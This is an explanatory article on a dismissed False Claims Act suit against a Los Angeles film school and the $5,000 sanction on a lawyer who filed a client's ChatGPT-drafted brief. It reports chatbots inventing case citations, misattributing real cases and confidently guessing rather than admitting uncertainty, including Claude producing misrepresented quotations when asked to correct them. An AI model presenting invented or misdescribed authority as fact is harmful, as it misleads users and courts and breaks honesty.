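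The judge's reason is not public, and neither TheWrap nor MyNewsLA mentioned the three-year limit. At this stage, a court can dismiss a claim as too old only if the delay is apparent from the complaint and other material it may consider. What an official should have known is often a factual dispute that has to wait for evidence. The judge may have concluded that the relators' description of the 2017 audit, together with the 2020 settlement, showed that the government had been on notice. The relators may also have failed to argue properly for the three-year limit in their brief, which the judge said cited almost no law.

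### The newer claims, and the end of the case

The two press accounts differ on how much of the conduct was too old. *Judge Tosses Suit Against LA Film School* reported that "much of" it was, which is more likely to be accurate than TheWrap's broader version. The relators described a few events after June 2018 in their October 2025 complaint, and reporters writing a short summary are more likely to drop a qualification than to invent one. If the narrower version is right, something other than age defeated the remaining claims, and neither outlet reported what it was.

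Lack of detail is the most probable reason the placement claims were dismissed, though the schools had several other defenses. To show that the 2019 Music Supervisors Guild jobs involved a False Claims Act violation, the relators had to connect them to a false report and then to federal money. For later years, they had only the school employee's remark to George Grimaldi. It was secondhand and included neither a sum nor an employer's name, so it would have difficulty meeting Rule 9(b).

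The graduation bonuses were probably the relators' best remaining claim. Chaib ran admissions when the plan began and could explain its link to the enrollment quota. But under the Department's 2015 guidance, he had to show that the plan was a cover for rewarding enrollment, and he could not point to a comparable plan at Full Sail. The releases may also have mattered again in October, if by then the judge took a different view of what the government had known.

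Chaib stayed at the school until 2021 and Phillips until 2022. Both were well placed to know if the paid placements had continued on the old scale after June 2018, even after Phillips moved to a consulting role. Their complaint is detailed for 2011 to 2017 but has little on later years, which suggests that the scheme shrank or stopped after the audit, or at least that they had little proof that it continued.

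It may also explain why the judge refused another amendment, though press reports did not give his reasons. The usual grounds for refusal, which the Supreme Court listed in *Foman v. Davis* (1962), include undue delay, bad faith, unfairness to the other side, repeated failure to fix the same faults, and futility. The last two fit this case best. Redrafting could not change when the events happened, and the relators had already had one chance to fix the complaint after a ruling identified its faults. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge has especially broad discretion to refuse when the plaintiff has amended before.

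The two sides also had little time. According to Republic Report, in the autumn of 2025 Judge Blumenfeld set a jury trial for October 2026, five months earlier than they had asked for. They were still arguing over the complaint when October 2026 arrived.

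## The brief written with ChatGPT

In April 2026, Kleiman filed the relators' brief opposing the second round of motions to dismiss, which Judge Blumenfeld wrote "he had not even fully read". Phillips admitted that he had drafted the brief with ChatGPT and given it to Kleiman, TheWrap reported. The judge wrote that Kleiman knew "his nonlawyer clients had prepared the brief using AI". The plural "clients" could include Chaib, but neither TheWrap nor MyNewsLA reported what part Chaib played, if any.

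The two outlets also did not report why a client was writing the brief. The judge had dismissed the previous complaint on 9 or 12 March, and the relators' new complaint, the defendants' motion and the opposition all followed within 52 days. The short time may explain why Kleiman accepted help, but a lawyer can read a brief and look up its citations in much less time than it takes to write one.

### What was wrong with it

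An opposition brief should cite the complaint and earlier decisions so that the judge can find the facts and law behind each claim. The judge found that this one contained "almost no citations to legal authority" or to the complaint, and that its arguments appeared "untethered" to the False Claims Act or Ninth Circuit law. *Judge Tosses Suit Against LA Film School* quotes both remarks from Variety.

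The relators could cite *Cochise*, which allowed them to invoke the three-year limit, and *Green*, which supported their position on the releases they had signed. A judge can find well-known decisions like these unaided but is much less likely to search a long complaint for passages that help the plaintiffs.

Of the few cases the brief cited, one does not exist, and two are real but irrelevant to the arguments they were cited for. Neither outlet named the three cases. If the brief had almost no citations, these may have been a large share of the total.

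The nonexistent case is a fabricated citation, a term that also covers quotations missing from the cited decision. The other two are a different problem, because a reader who checks only that the cases exist will not notice anything wrong.

It is also unclear who found the errors. Often the opposing party does. French lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI errors includes a Minnesota suit against Citibank in which the bank pointed out the nonexistent cases in its reply brief. But some litigants have no opponent able to do this. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case from November 2025, the opposing party had no lawyer, and the court had to investigate the citations itself. In a Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides filed AI-assisted briefs citing nonexistent cases, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*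 (2026).

The film school's lawyers had good reason to look up the cases the relators cited before replying. Judge Blumenfeld was also likely to check them. Eleven months before Kleiman filed the brief, the judge had searched for a missing case in another suit and ordered the plaintiff to produce it.

Several details that would help explain the errors are not public, including the version of ChatGPT, Phillips's prompts, whether the chatbot searched the web, and whether he gave it the complaint and the defendants' motion. A chatbot can cite the paragraphs of a complaint reliably only if it has the document, so the brief may have few such citations because Phillips described the case in his own words and asked for arguments. Or he may have had the documents open and not known that a brief needs these citations. Some of the faults could be his own, but nobody has published the draft or the chat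 that would show this.

### How a chatbot produces a false citation

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. Legal citations are easy to produce this way because their form hardly varies: two parties' names, the volume and page of a printed series of decisions, and the court and year.

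In *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal* (2025), Judge Blumenfeld gave an example of how convincing a bad citation can look. The plaintiff had cited a supposed 2009 decision, *Shell Petroleum N.V. v. Republic of Costa Rica*, and given its location as 608 F. Supp. 2d 269 (S.D.N.Y.). The numbers point to page 269 in volume 608 of the Federal Supplement, second series, a printed set of federal trial court decisions. "S.D.N.Y." is the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan. The judge could not find the case after "multiple search attempts".

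Each part of the citation is plausible. Shell Petroleum N.V. was a party to a real federal case in California in the 1980s, people do sue foreign states in Manhattan, and volume 608 contains decisions from 2009. Whether or not a chatbot wrote it, the citation has the features that a language model reproduces easily. Charlotin told the French news agency AFP that legal citations always follow the same format, so an AI can fill it in with an invented case.

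The link between a particular case and its page number is harder for a model to reproduce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, analyzed this kind of "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. They distinguished facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, from arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays. A model can learn spelling from many examples and apply it to a new word, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from another's. They showed mathematically that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong immediately after that training.

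Page numbers are arbitrary in the same way. Judges have cited *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* so often that its citation appears many times in a model's training text. A routine trial court ruling may appear there once or not at all, and a model can't predict its volume or page from the parties' names.

This would do little harm if the model answered "I don't know". Kalai and his colleagues argued that the later stages of training and testing discourage that answer, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

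One proposal is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If *p* is the probability that the model's guess is right, the average score for guessing is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is only 50 percent sure would lose four points on average by guessing, so it would score higher by saying it doesn't know.

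OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models alongside the paper. On a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and almost never declined to answer. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined to answer about half. Ranking the models by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

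A request for a legal brief probably makes the model more likely to invent cases. The user wants an argument for one side, and legal arguments often state that courts have held something and then cite a case. If no court has held it, the helpful reply is that the argument lacks support. But in the text the model learned from, a citation almost always follows such a statement. A lawyer should therefore most expect to find invented cases where the argument is weakest.

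The same process can attach a real case to the wrong point. A decision's name may appear many times near the right subject in a model's training text without the model having learned what the court decided. Errors can occur even when a lawyer starts with real cases. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a Kentucky case, the lawyer researched relevant cases himself, then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favorable arguments. Charlotin's database records three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones in the resulting filing.

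### What searching the web or a legal database changes

Many AI tools now search the web or a collection of court decisions before they answer, then give the language model the most relevant passages to base its answer on. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented cases less likely because the model can copy a case's name and page number from a retrieved document. The user often gets a link to check as well.

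Searching the web does less to prevent misreading. The search may return a decision that shares some words with the question but concerns another issue. The model may then present a losing party's argument as the court's conclusion, or omit that a higher court later reversed the decision. ChatGPT has been able to search the web since 2024, so Phillips could probably have had it look for cases. The nonexistent case would be easier to explain if ChatGPT did not search, but it does not prove that.

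Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested how well legal research products avoid these mistakes. They put just over 200 questions to tools sold by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to OpenAI's GPT-4 without a legal database. Some were ordinary research questions. Others contained a false premise, asked for a simple fact about a case, or had answers that depended on the state or on a recent change in the law. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted one as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

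By that measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions, Westlaw's AI research tool on 33 percent, and GPT-4 on 43 percent. The journal version appeared in 2025, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the range of 17 to 33 percent for retrieval tools. But the researchers tested the products in 2024 and chose many of the questions to expose weaknesses. The figures suggest that a legal database reduces errors without eliminating them, but they are a less reliable guide to how often a lawyer would have encountered one in April 2026.

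A later comparison tested a version of ChatGPT closer to what Phillips may have used. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published results on about 200 American legal research questions. They covered ChatGPT with web search, three specialized research products, and lawyers working without AI. ChatGPT scored 80 percent for accuracy, about the same as the specialized products and above the lawyers' 71 percent. It scored 70 percent for citing suitable authority, below the specialized products' average of 76 percent. Someone without legal training could therefore get a mostly correct answer from ChatGPT and still be unable to tell whether it cited the right cases.

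Models have improved since both tests, but errors still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit wrote that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies, according to Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data.

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California, which covers the same district as Judge Blumenfeld's court, warns on its website that AI may invent cases, omit controlling precedents, or apply the wrong court's rules. The omission of precedents is similar to Judge Blumenfeld's complaint about the missing law, and a database search would not have fixed that problem unless someone had asked the right legal question.

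### Checking one citation

A lawyer can check a citation in four steps, and finding the case is only the first. For example, suppose a brief for Phillips and Chaib had cited a real case, *United States ex rel. Hyatt v. Northrop*, 91 F.3d 1211 (9th Cir. 1996), to show that whistleblowers may use the three-year limit.

To check that the case exists, the lawyer opens volume 91 of the Federal Reporter, third series, at page 1211, in a library or an online database, and compares the names, court and year. They match. For the Shell citation, this step would have been enough. A failed search by name does not quite prove that a case doesn't exist, since databases differ in what they hold and names can contain typing errors. But this citation gives an exact page in a published volume, so the lawyer can see whether a different decision is printed there.

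To check whether a decision supports the point, the lawyer reads it. In *Hyatt*, the appeals court allowed relators to use the three-year limit, so the citation is accurate on that point. But the court also started the three years when the relator learned the facts, so the decision as a whole would have hurt Phillips and Chaib.

To check whether a case is still good law, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions discussing the case and flags those that reverse or reject it. Looking up *Hyatt* in a citator would lead to *Cochise*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the part of *Hyatt* that harmed the relators.

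Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal trial judges in Los Angeles unless the Supreme Court has ruled otherwise. A brief should therefore cite *Cochise*, the newer Supreme Court decision. The Shell case would not have bound Judge Blumenfeld even if it had existed, because one federal trial court does not have to follow another.

Looking up the three cases in the April brief would have shown that one did not exist, and reading the other two would have shown that they were irrelevant. Looking up three cases takes a few minutes, and reading them takes a few hours at most.

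The brief's other main fault was that it lacked citations it needed, which Kleiman could not have discovered by checking the citations it did contain. To notice the omissions, he had to compare the brief with the defendants' motion and ask, for each argument, what law answered it and which paragraphs of the complaint supplied the facts. The fourth step might have led him to ask this, since a lawyer looking for binding decisions would have seen how little Ninth Circuit law the brief contained.

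Leaving the checking to the chatbot is risky. A Louisiana lawyer learned from a law clerk that a draft written with Anthropic's Claude contained fabricated quotations. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, The Straits Times reported. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Software built for checking can help with the first step. Charlotin has developed one such program, but he told AFP that he could not guarantee it would make no mistakes.

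### How many such filings there are

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the best-known measure of how often AI errors reach the courts. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and discussed this more than in passing. He began collecting them in April 2023. He records fabricated cases and quotations, real authorities that a filing misrepresents, and outdated law.

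The list roughly tripled in less than ten months. At the end of December 2025 it had 712 decisions, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By June 2026 it had about 1,600 from 35 countries, most of them from the United States (1,116), followed by Canada (173), Australia (74) and Britain (59). On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 American cases. Judge Blumenfeld's ruling came 13 days later and is not in that count.

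Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves. In October, Vaquill AI counted 885 of these entries and 587 involving a lawyer. But the lawyers' cases have risen from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. A man without legal training drafted the film school brief and a lawyer filed it, so a count by party would put it with the lawyers' cases and obscure how the errors got into it.

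These numbers don't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are and the database leaves out fabricated citations that went unnoticed. The total can rise while the tools improve. If 10,000 AI-assisted briefs were filed in one year and 10 percent contained a fabricated case, there would be 1,000 bad briefs. If the rate fell to 2 percent the next year but the number of briefs rose to 100,000, there would be 2,000. Some of the growth probably comes from better detection and reporting, since judges and opponents have become more alert and Charlotin relies partly on volunteers to send him cases.

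Comparisons between tools have the same weakness. The Straits Times reported that the data suggest specialized legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots. Among the lawyers' cases that Vaquill AI counted, about 57 involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and some 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. Telling which kind of tool makes more mistakes would also require knowing how many lawyers use each, and in most of the lawyers' cases the database does not identify the tool. The Magesh test is better evidence of which tools are more reliable because the researchers gave every tool the same questions.

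Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to study the lawyers and found that most worked alone or in small firms. Small practices may have fewer people to check a draft. They may also be less able to catch an error before it reaches a judge, so this finding, too, describes only lawyers whom courts caught.

The database can also include errors that AI did not cause. In the Missouri case *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the court eventually accepted a technical audit suggesting that the errors had a human source, yet the case remained on the list. Charlotin notes this in the entry and acknowledges that including some unconfirmed cases is a judgment call.

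Missed cases are probably a larger problem than wrongly included ones, especially when the cited decision is real. A judge or clerk who cannot find a case at the stated page knows at once that something is wrong, but to discover that a real case does not support an argument, someone has to read the case and understand the argument. Two of the three bad citations in the film school brief were of this second kind, and they might well have gone unnoticed if the nonexistent case had not given the reader a reason to check the rest.

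## The lawyer's duties and the $5,000 fine

Judge Blumenfeld fined Kleiman for a brief that Phillips had written, because federal courts hold lawyers responsible for whatever they file, no matter who wrote it. The judge also requires lawyers to tell him when a filing contains AI-generated text, and Kleiman did not. A lawyer can break either duty without breaking the other. For example, a lawyer who checks every citation in a ChatGPT draft but doesn't disclose that ChatGPT wrote it breaks only the disclosure requirement.

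### What a lawyer's signature certifies

The general rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a lawyer to sign every brief filed for a client. By presenting the brief to the court, the lawyer certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay, and that its legal arguments are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer also certifies that the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation, and that any denials of the other side's factual claims have a similar basis.

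The certification covers only what the lawyer believes after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so it does not guarantee that all of this is correct. What is reasonable depends partly on how much time the lawyer had and where the information came from. Lawyers often have to rely on clients for facts, and Phillips knew far more than Kleiman about how the film school had dealt with its vendors. But Phillips did not know the law better than Kleiman, so Kleiman could not reasonably rely on him or his chatbot for what the Ninth Circuit had decided.

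Fabricated citations fall under Rule 11(b)(2), the certification about legal arguments, but they don't fit it perfectly, because an argument can be sound even if the case cited for it does not exist. For example, a brief that cited an invented decision to show that relators may use the three-year limit would still be right on that point, because the Supreme Court decided it in *Cochise*. In *In re Keegan Management Co. Securities Litigation* (1996), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge cannot sanction lawyers over a well-founded complaint merely because they failed to investigate before filing it. A lawyer with one false citation in an otherwise sound brief might try to rely on that decision. *Keegan* offered Kleiman little help, since the judge also found that the brief's arguments appeared to have no connection to the False Claims Act or Ninth Circuit law.

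The duty to check is personal. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court reasoned that lawyers who sign a paper vouch that they have applied their own judgment to it, and cannot leave that to a partner or a trusted subordinate. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a lawyer in New York who let other people use his login for the court's electronic filing system to submit papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorized. One of the papers still contained a line in which a chatbot introduced its "more coherent version of the text". In August 2025 a magistrate judge recommended sanctions, partly because the lawyer had abandoned duties that he could not delegate. The AI text was evidence of this, not a separate offense.

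California's state courts take a similar view. In December 2025 an appeals court ordered Fahim Farivar, a Los Angeles lawyer, to pay $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated cases. Opposing counsel had accused him of using AI, but the court did not need to decide whether he had, because "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse*, 2025).

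### Sanctions on the court's own motion

Rule 11 sanctions often start with a request from the opposing side, which must send the request to the lawyer first and wait 21 days before filing it. A lawyer who withdraws the faulty paper in that time avoids the request. Under Rule 11(c)(3), a judge can also act without a request by issuing an order to show cause, which describes the suspect conduct and requires the lawyer to explain why it did not break the rule.

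The 21-day grace period does not apply when judges act on their own initiative, so withdrawing the brief does not protect the lawyer. The Ninth Circuit has therefore said that judges should ordinarily reserve these sanctions for conduct "akin to contempt", meaning worse than an ordinary mistake. Failing to notice that a brief misdescribed a real case might not qualify, but filing an unfinished brief that the lawyer knew a chatbot had written comes much closer to qualifying.

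Rule 11(c) also limits the penalty to what is enough to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from doing the same thing. If no one has asked for a penalty, the judge can order a fine payable to the court but cannot make the lawyer pay the other side's legal fees. If Kleiman's fine was imposed under Rule 11 and no one had asked for it, the film school received none of the $5,000, although its lawyers had to answer the brief.

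### Judge Blumenfeld's rule on AI

A standing order is a judge's own set of written rules for every case assigned to that judge. Section 5(c) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Assigned to Judge Stanley Blumenfeld, Jr* (2026) applies to a party who uses generative AI for "any portion of a brief, pleading, or other filing". The party must attach "a separate declaration disclosing the use of artificial intelligence". The declaration must also certify that the filer has reviewed the source material and verified that the AI-generated content is accurate and meets the filer's Rule 11 obligations.

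The order permits the use of AI, and section 5(c) mentions ChatGPT by name. Phillips could have drafted the whole brief with it, as long as Kleiman had checked the brief and attached the declaration. Because the declaration is a separate document, a lawyer has to state deliberately that the checking was done, rather than leave it implied by a signature. A lawyer who falsely swore to have checked the citations would be in much worse trouble than one who had only filed a bad brief.

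The wording also fits a draft supplied by a client. Phillips, a party, had used generative AI, and Kleiman, as the filer, had to certify the result. A lawyer who receives a polished draft from a client may not know how it was produced and would have to ask, but the judge found that Kleiman already knew.

He almost certainly knew about the order. Its first page warns in capitals that it controls the case, and it instructs the plaintiff's lawyer to serve a copy on every other party. It also requires each citation to identify the specific page relied on, and a lawyer who looks for that page will discover if the decision does not exist.

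A different rule, Rule 16(f), allows a judge to sanction a party or lawyer who disobeys a scheduling or other pretrial order, even if they did not act in bad faith. In *Ayers v. City of Richmond* (1990), the Ninth Circuit upheld sanctions against a lawyer who missed a settlement conference because the date had "slipped by him". A missing AI declaration is therefore easier to punish than an inadequate inquiry, because the judge needs to establish only that someone used AI and that nobody disclosed it.

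### The findings against Kleiman

In a ruling quoted by TheWrap, Judge Blumenfeld called the brief "obviously deficient". He found that Kleiman had not read all of it and had not checked that the cited cases were real, "let alone that they supported the brief's assertions". Kleiman knew when he filed the brief that his clients had used AI.

The failure to read the brief is the hardest of these findings to excuse. A lawyer has no basis for vouching for parts of a brief they have not read. The standing order limits an opposition brief to 7,000 words unless the judge allows more, and most adults could read that in about half an hour. Checking the law, by contrast, takes longer and requires judgment, and even a careful lawyer can get it wrong.

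Kleiman knew the text came from AI, which made the other failures worse. Some lawyers have filed false citations because a colleague or an expert gave them AI-generated material without saying so, and they can argue that they had no reason to suspect it. Kleiman had reason to be careful because the author had no legal training and ChatGPT was known for inventing cases.

Neither TheWrap nor MyNewsLA reported how Kleiman explained himself to the judge. Other lawyers have often pleaded ignorance or lack of time. Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge in California, complained that attorneys kept arguing they had not known AI could produce false information. In a California wage suit, a lawyer named Dal Bon admitted that, under time pressure, he had used about six AI tools and had them check each other. He conceded that this "was simply not enough", according to Law360's *Calif. Wage Suit Settles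 Months After Atty Admits To AI Mishap*. A plea of ignorance would have been hard to believe by April 2026, nearly three years after a widely publicized New York case in which lawyers had filed invented decisions from ChatGPT.

The two outlets gave different reasons for the fine. *Judge Tosses Suit Against LA Film School* reported that Kleiman had submitted a brief without disclosing that AI had written it, which would breach the standing order. TheWrap reported that the fine was for using an AI-written filing, but the standing order allows that. It quoted the judge on reading and checking, which Rule 11 covers. Neither outlet named the rule behind the fine.

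The fine probably rested on Rule 11 and Rule 16(f) together, since Judge Blumenfeld had cited both when he threatened lawyers with sanctions over AI in 2024 and 2025. Federal judges can also punish abuse of the court under their inherent power, but in the Ninth Circuit this generally requires bad faith or its equivalent. The published quotations describe serious neglect by Kleiman but no attempt to deceive anyone.

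Neither outlet mentioned a penalty for the firm, Kleiman / Rajaram, which fits Rule 11 less well because the rule normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by one of its lawyers. A September 2025 calendar of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) lists Pooja Rajaram alongside Kleiman as counsel for the relators, but the reports name only Kleiman. The judge may have had a reason to spare the firm, or the reporters may have left out its penalty.

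### Why the relators needed a lawyer at all

The reports also mention no penalty for Phillips or Chaib. A judge could not have fined them under Rule 11 anyway, because it bars monetary sanctions against a represented party for an unsupported legal argument. National Law Review's *Are AI Tools Practicing Law?* (2026) describes the general position that sanctions for a filing made without a good-faith basis fall on the attorney of record, not the client. Clients cannot be expected to know whether a court decision supports an argument.

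The standing order gave the judge more discretion. It allows monetary sanctions against "the offending party and counsel" for breaking the court's orders, and Rule 16(f) also covers parties. But fining Phillips would have been harsh. According to the judge's findings, Kleiman knew how the brief had been produced, so Phillips does not appear to have misled his own lawyer.

In most federal civil cases, Phillips could have signed and filed the brief himself. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1654, allows people to conduct "their own cases personally or by counsel". Someone who represents himself takes on the Rule 11 duties and can be fined for breaking them. But Phillips could not represent himself in a qui tam suit, because the relator is suing over the government's loss.

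The Ninth Circuit held in *Stoner v. Santa Clara County Office of Education* (2007) that a relator cannot bring such a suit without a lawyer. James Stoner, who was representing himself, had accused California education officials of obtaining federal money by false claims. Although he had a personal stake in any recovery, the court held that he was also representing the United States and that a judgment against him could bind the government. A relator who argued badly could therefore lose a claim that belonged to the public. Judge Blumenfeld's standing order similarly allows individuals to represent themselves only "in their individual capacities".

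*Stoner* does not stop a relator from helping to write a brief. Phillips and Chaib understood the school's records and pay plans, and a good lawyer would have wanted them to comment on a draft or even write the factual sections. Kleiman could have used Phillips's whole text if he had read it, checked it against the law and corrected the errors. The work would then have been his for the purposes of Rule 11.

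When a lawyer signs a relator's brief without reading it, the suit formally complies with *Stoner*, but the government loses the protection the decision was meant to provide. Someone without legal training is then arguing the United States' claim, and no lawyer has decided whether the arguments are any good. The government had left this case to the relators, so its lawyers were not there to correct the brief either. This makes Kleiman's conduct more serious than the same neglect would be in a private dispute, where only the client's claim is at risk.

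If Kleiman could not do the work, he still had better options. He could have passed the brief to Rajaram or asked for more time, although Judge Blumenfeld grants extensions only for good cause. Withdrawing would have been riskier for the clients, who could not have continued without another lawyer. The standing order also keeps a lawyer responsible for a case until the judge approves the withdrawal.

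A lawyer who lets a client develop legal arguments in ChatGPT also risks exposing those arguments to the other side. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that the confidentiality covering conversations with a lawyer did not protect a criminal defendant's chats with an AI, even though he had used them to prepare for talks with his lawyer. The ruling does not bind courts in Los Angeles, and it concerned files that investigators had obtained with a search warrant. But the film school's lawyers could have cited it if they had sought Phillips's chats.

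### Two earlier cases before the same judge

Judge Blumenfeld had dealt with undisclosed AI use at least twice before. In both cases he noticed errors in a filing, ordered the plaintiff to say whether AI was used, and issued an order to show cause when the answer did not satisfy him. He may have handled the film school brief the same way, which would explain how Phillips came to admit using ChatGPT.

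In *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton*, the plaintiff's lawyer used AI to draft a motion to send the case back to state court. The motion contained what the judge called "considerable errors", including a citation to a nonexistent case. In response to a question from the judge, the lawyer filed a declaration admitting the use of AI tools. In its *Order to Show Cause re Sanctions* of 26 September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote that the lawyer gave no reason for failing to disclose the AI use and only a "thin explanation" for the errors.

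The judge had already found that both sides failed to hold a proper discussion before going to court, and had warned them about sanctions. The plaintiff then filed the motion on 11 September, five days late, and conferred with Booz Allen only that day. The local rules require that discussion at least a week before a motion. The judge issued a "final warning" over the late filing, and the AI problem became the third violation. He ordered the plaintiff to explain at a conference the next day why she and her lawyer should not face sanctions under Rules 11 and 16(f).

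*Flowz Digital v. Dalal* resembles the film school case more closely. Both filings opposed a motion to dismiss, and both cited one case that the judge could not find and two real ones that seemed to have little to do with the argument. In *Flowz*, the missing case was the *Shell Petroleum* decision. The plaintiff's lawyer, Omid Khalifeh, declared that an AI tool had helped identify possible authorities and organize the arguments early in the drafting. He did not explain why he had not disclosed its use.

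Khalifeh defended his citations of the two real cases. He said he had cited *In re Daou Systems* for the principle that a claim over an injury the plaintiff suffered directly is different from one brought on a company's behalf. The judge replied that *Daou* did not address that difference. Khalifeh had cited *S.E.C. v. Cross Financial Services* to show that a judge should not resolve factual disputes about corporate structure early in a case. That decision was about whether a court had jurisdiction over a particular kind of defendant in a securities case. A court might well accept both principles, but neither decision was about the principle he cited it for.

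In its *Order to Show Cause re Sanctions* in that case, dated 5 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California gave the plaintiff and Khalifeh a week to respond in writing and attach a copy of *Shell Petroleum*. The judge had already put the case on hold and closed it administratively, so to show that he could still act, he cited *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990), in which the Supreme Court allowed judges to consider sanctions after a case has ended. *Cooter & Gell* treats a lawyer's misconduct as separate from the question of who should win, which supports treating Kleiman's fine separately from the dismissal.

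Neither order set a penalty, so there is no figure to compare with Kleiman's $5,000. It is not clear from the orders whether Judge Blumenfeld later imposed one. In both, he threatened the client as well as the lawyer, although under Rule 11 he could not have fined a represented client for a bad legal argument.

Mortazavi's lawyer had a record of breaking the judge's orders, and neither outlet reported anything similar about Kleiman. But the lawyers in both earlier cases had at least used the AI tools themselves, and Khalifeh could say what he thought his cases stood for. Kleiman filed another person's AI draft without finishing it. The orders in both earlier cases were already public, so a quick search for the judge's name and AI would probably have warned him.

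### How large the fine was, and the State Bar

A $5,000 fine is ordinary for this kind of misconduct. In June 2023, a New York judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay the same amount in the ChatGPT case that first brought the problem to wide attention. Fred Slaughter, another judge in the federal district that includes Los Angeles, fined the law firm Hagens Berman and one of its partners $10,000 over four briefs in a suit involving the owner of OnlyFans. He fined their co-counsel, who had used ChatGPT on parts of the briefs, another $3,000, according to ABA Journal's *Plaintiffs firm fined for filing 'hallucinated' material in OnlyFans case*. Those fines total $13,000, or an average of $3,250 per brief, compared with Kleiman's $5,000 for one filing.

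Other sanctions have been much smaller or much larger than the $5,000 fine. Three days before the film school ruling, a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a defense lawyer $1,000 for repeated violations of Rule 11(b)(2). Legal 500's *DON’T USE GENAI!* (2026), which reproduces that order, reports that some sanctions have reached $80,000. The largest sums usually include the other side's legal fees, so they partly reflect the work the false citations caused.

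Section 6068(o) of California's Business and Professions Code requires lawyers to report court sanctions against them to the State Bar, which licenses and disciplines lawyers, within 30 days of learning of the sanction. The law exempts fines below $1,000 and sanctions for failing to hand over evidence. Section 6086.7 requires the court to notify the State Bar too, with the same exemptions. A state law may not be able to impose that duty on a federal judge, but the lawyer's duty applies whichever court ordered the fine. Kleiman's report would have been due around 22 November 2026.

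In September 2026 a Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99, one cent less than the amount that must be reported to the State Bar (Capriel, 2026). The lawyer had filed several motions with nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations. By number of filings alone, that was worse than what Kleiman did, but the fine was a fifth of the size. The judge must have chosen the figure to punish the lawyer without involving the State Bar.

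Judge Blumenfeld made no such choice. The fine was five times the threshold, so Kleiman had to report it. For an established lawyer, a State Bar inquiry and the publicity are probably more serious than losing $5,000. The State Bar decides for itself whether to investigate, and a report is not a finding of misconduct. It might consider whether a lawyer was competent and honest with the court.

A small fine doesn't rule out discipline, either. Dal Bon had to pay only $250 in the wage suit, but the judge also struck his motion and referred him to the court's professional conduct committee. The Pennsylvania judge sent the $1,000 order to the state's disciplinary board and required the lawyer to certify that he had personally reviewed any further filings in the case. The $999.99 fine avoided an automatic notice, but anyone could still complain to the State Bar.

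### The argument over disclosure orders

Lawyers already had to check their citations before ChatGPT existed, so a judge may not need an extra rule for AI. Law professor Maura Grossman, retired federal judge Paul Grimm and computer scientist Daniel Brown argued in the journal *Judicature* in 2023 that existing rules were enough. Rule 11 covers an invented case whether it came from a chatbot, a careless assistant or the lawyer. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule on AI but decided against it in 2024. It reminded lawyers that they were responsible for their filings and that using AI would be no excuse.

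Grossman and Grimm also raised practical objections in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. About 2 percent of the country's more than 1,600 federal trial and magistrate judges had issued such orders by early 2024, and the details varied. Leslie Kobayashi, a judge in Hawaii, required lawyers to name the AI tool they had used. Two judges in California advised lawyers to keep their prompts. Grossman thought that lawyers would respond by avoiding AI altogether, even where it was useful. Grimm warned that lawyers who worked in several courts would be more likely to break a rule by accident. Both preferred a single rule for each district.

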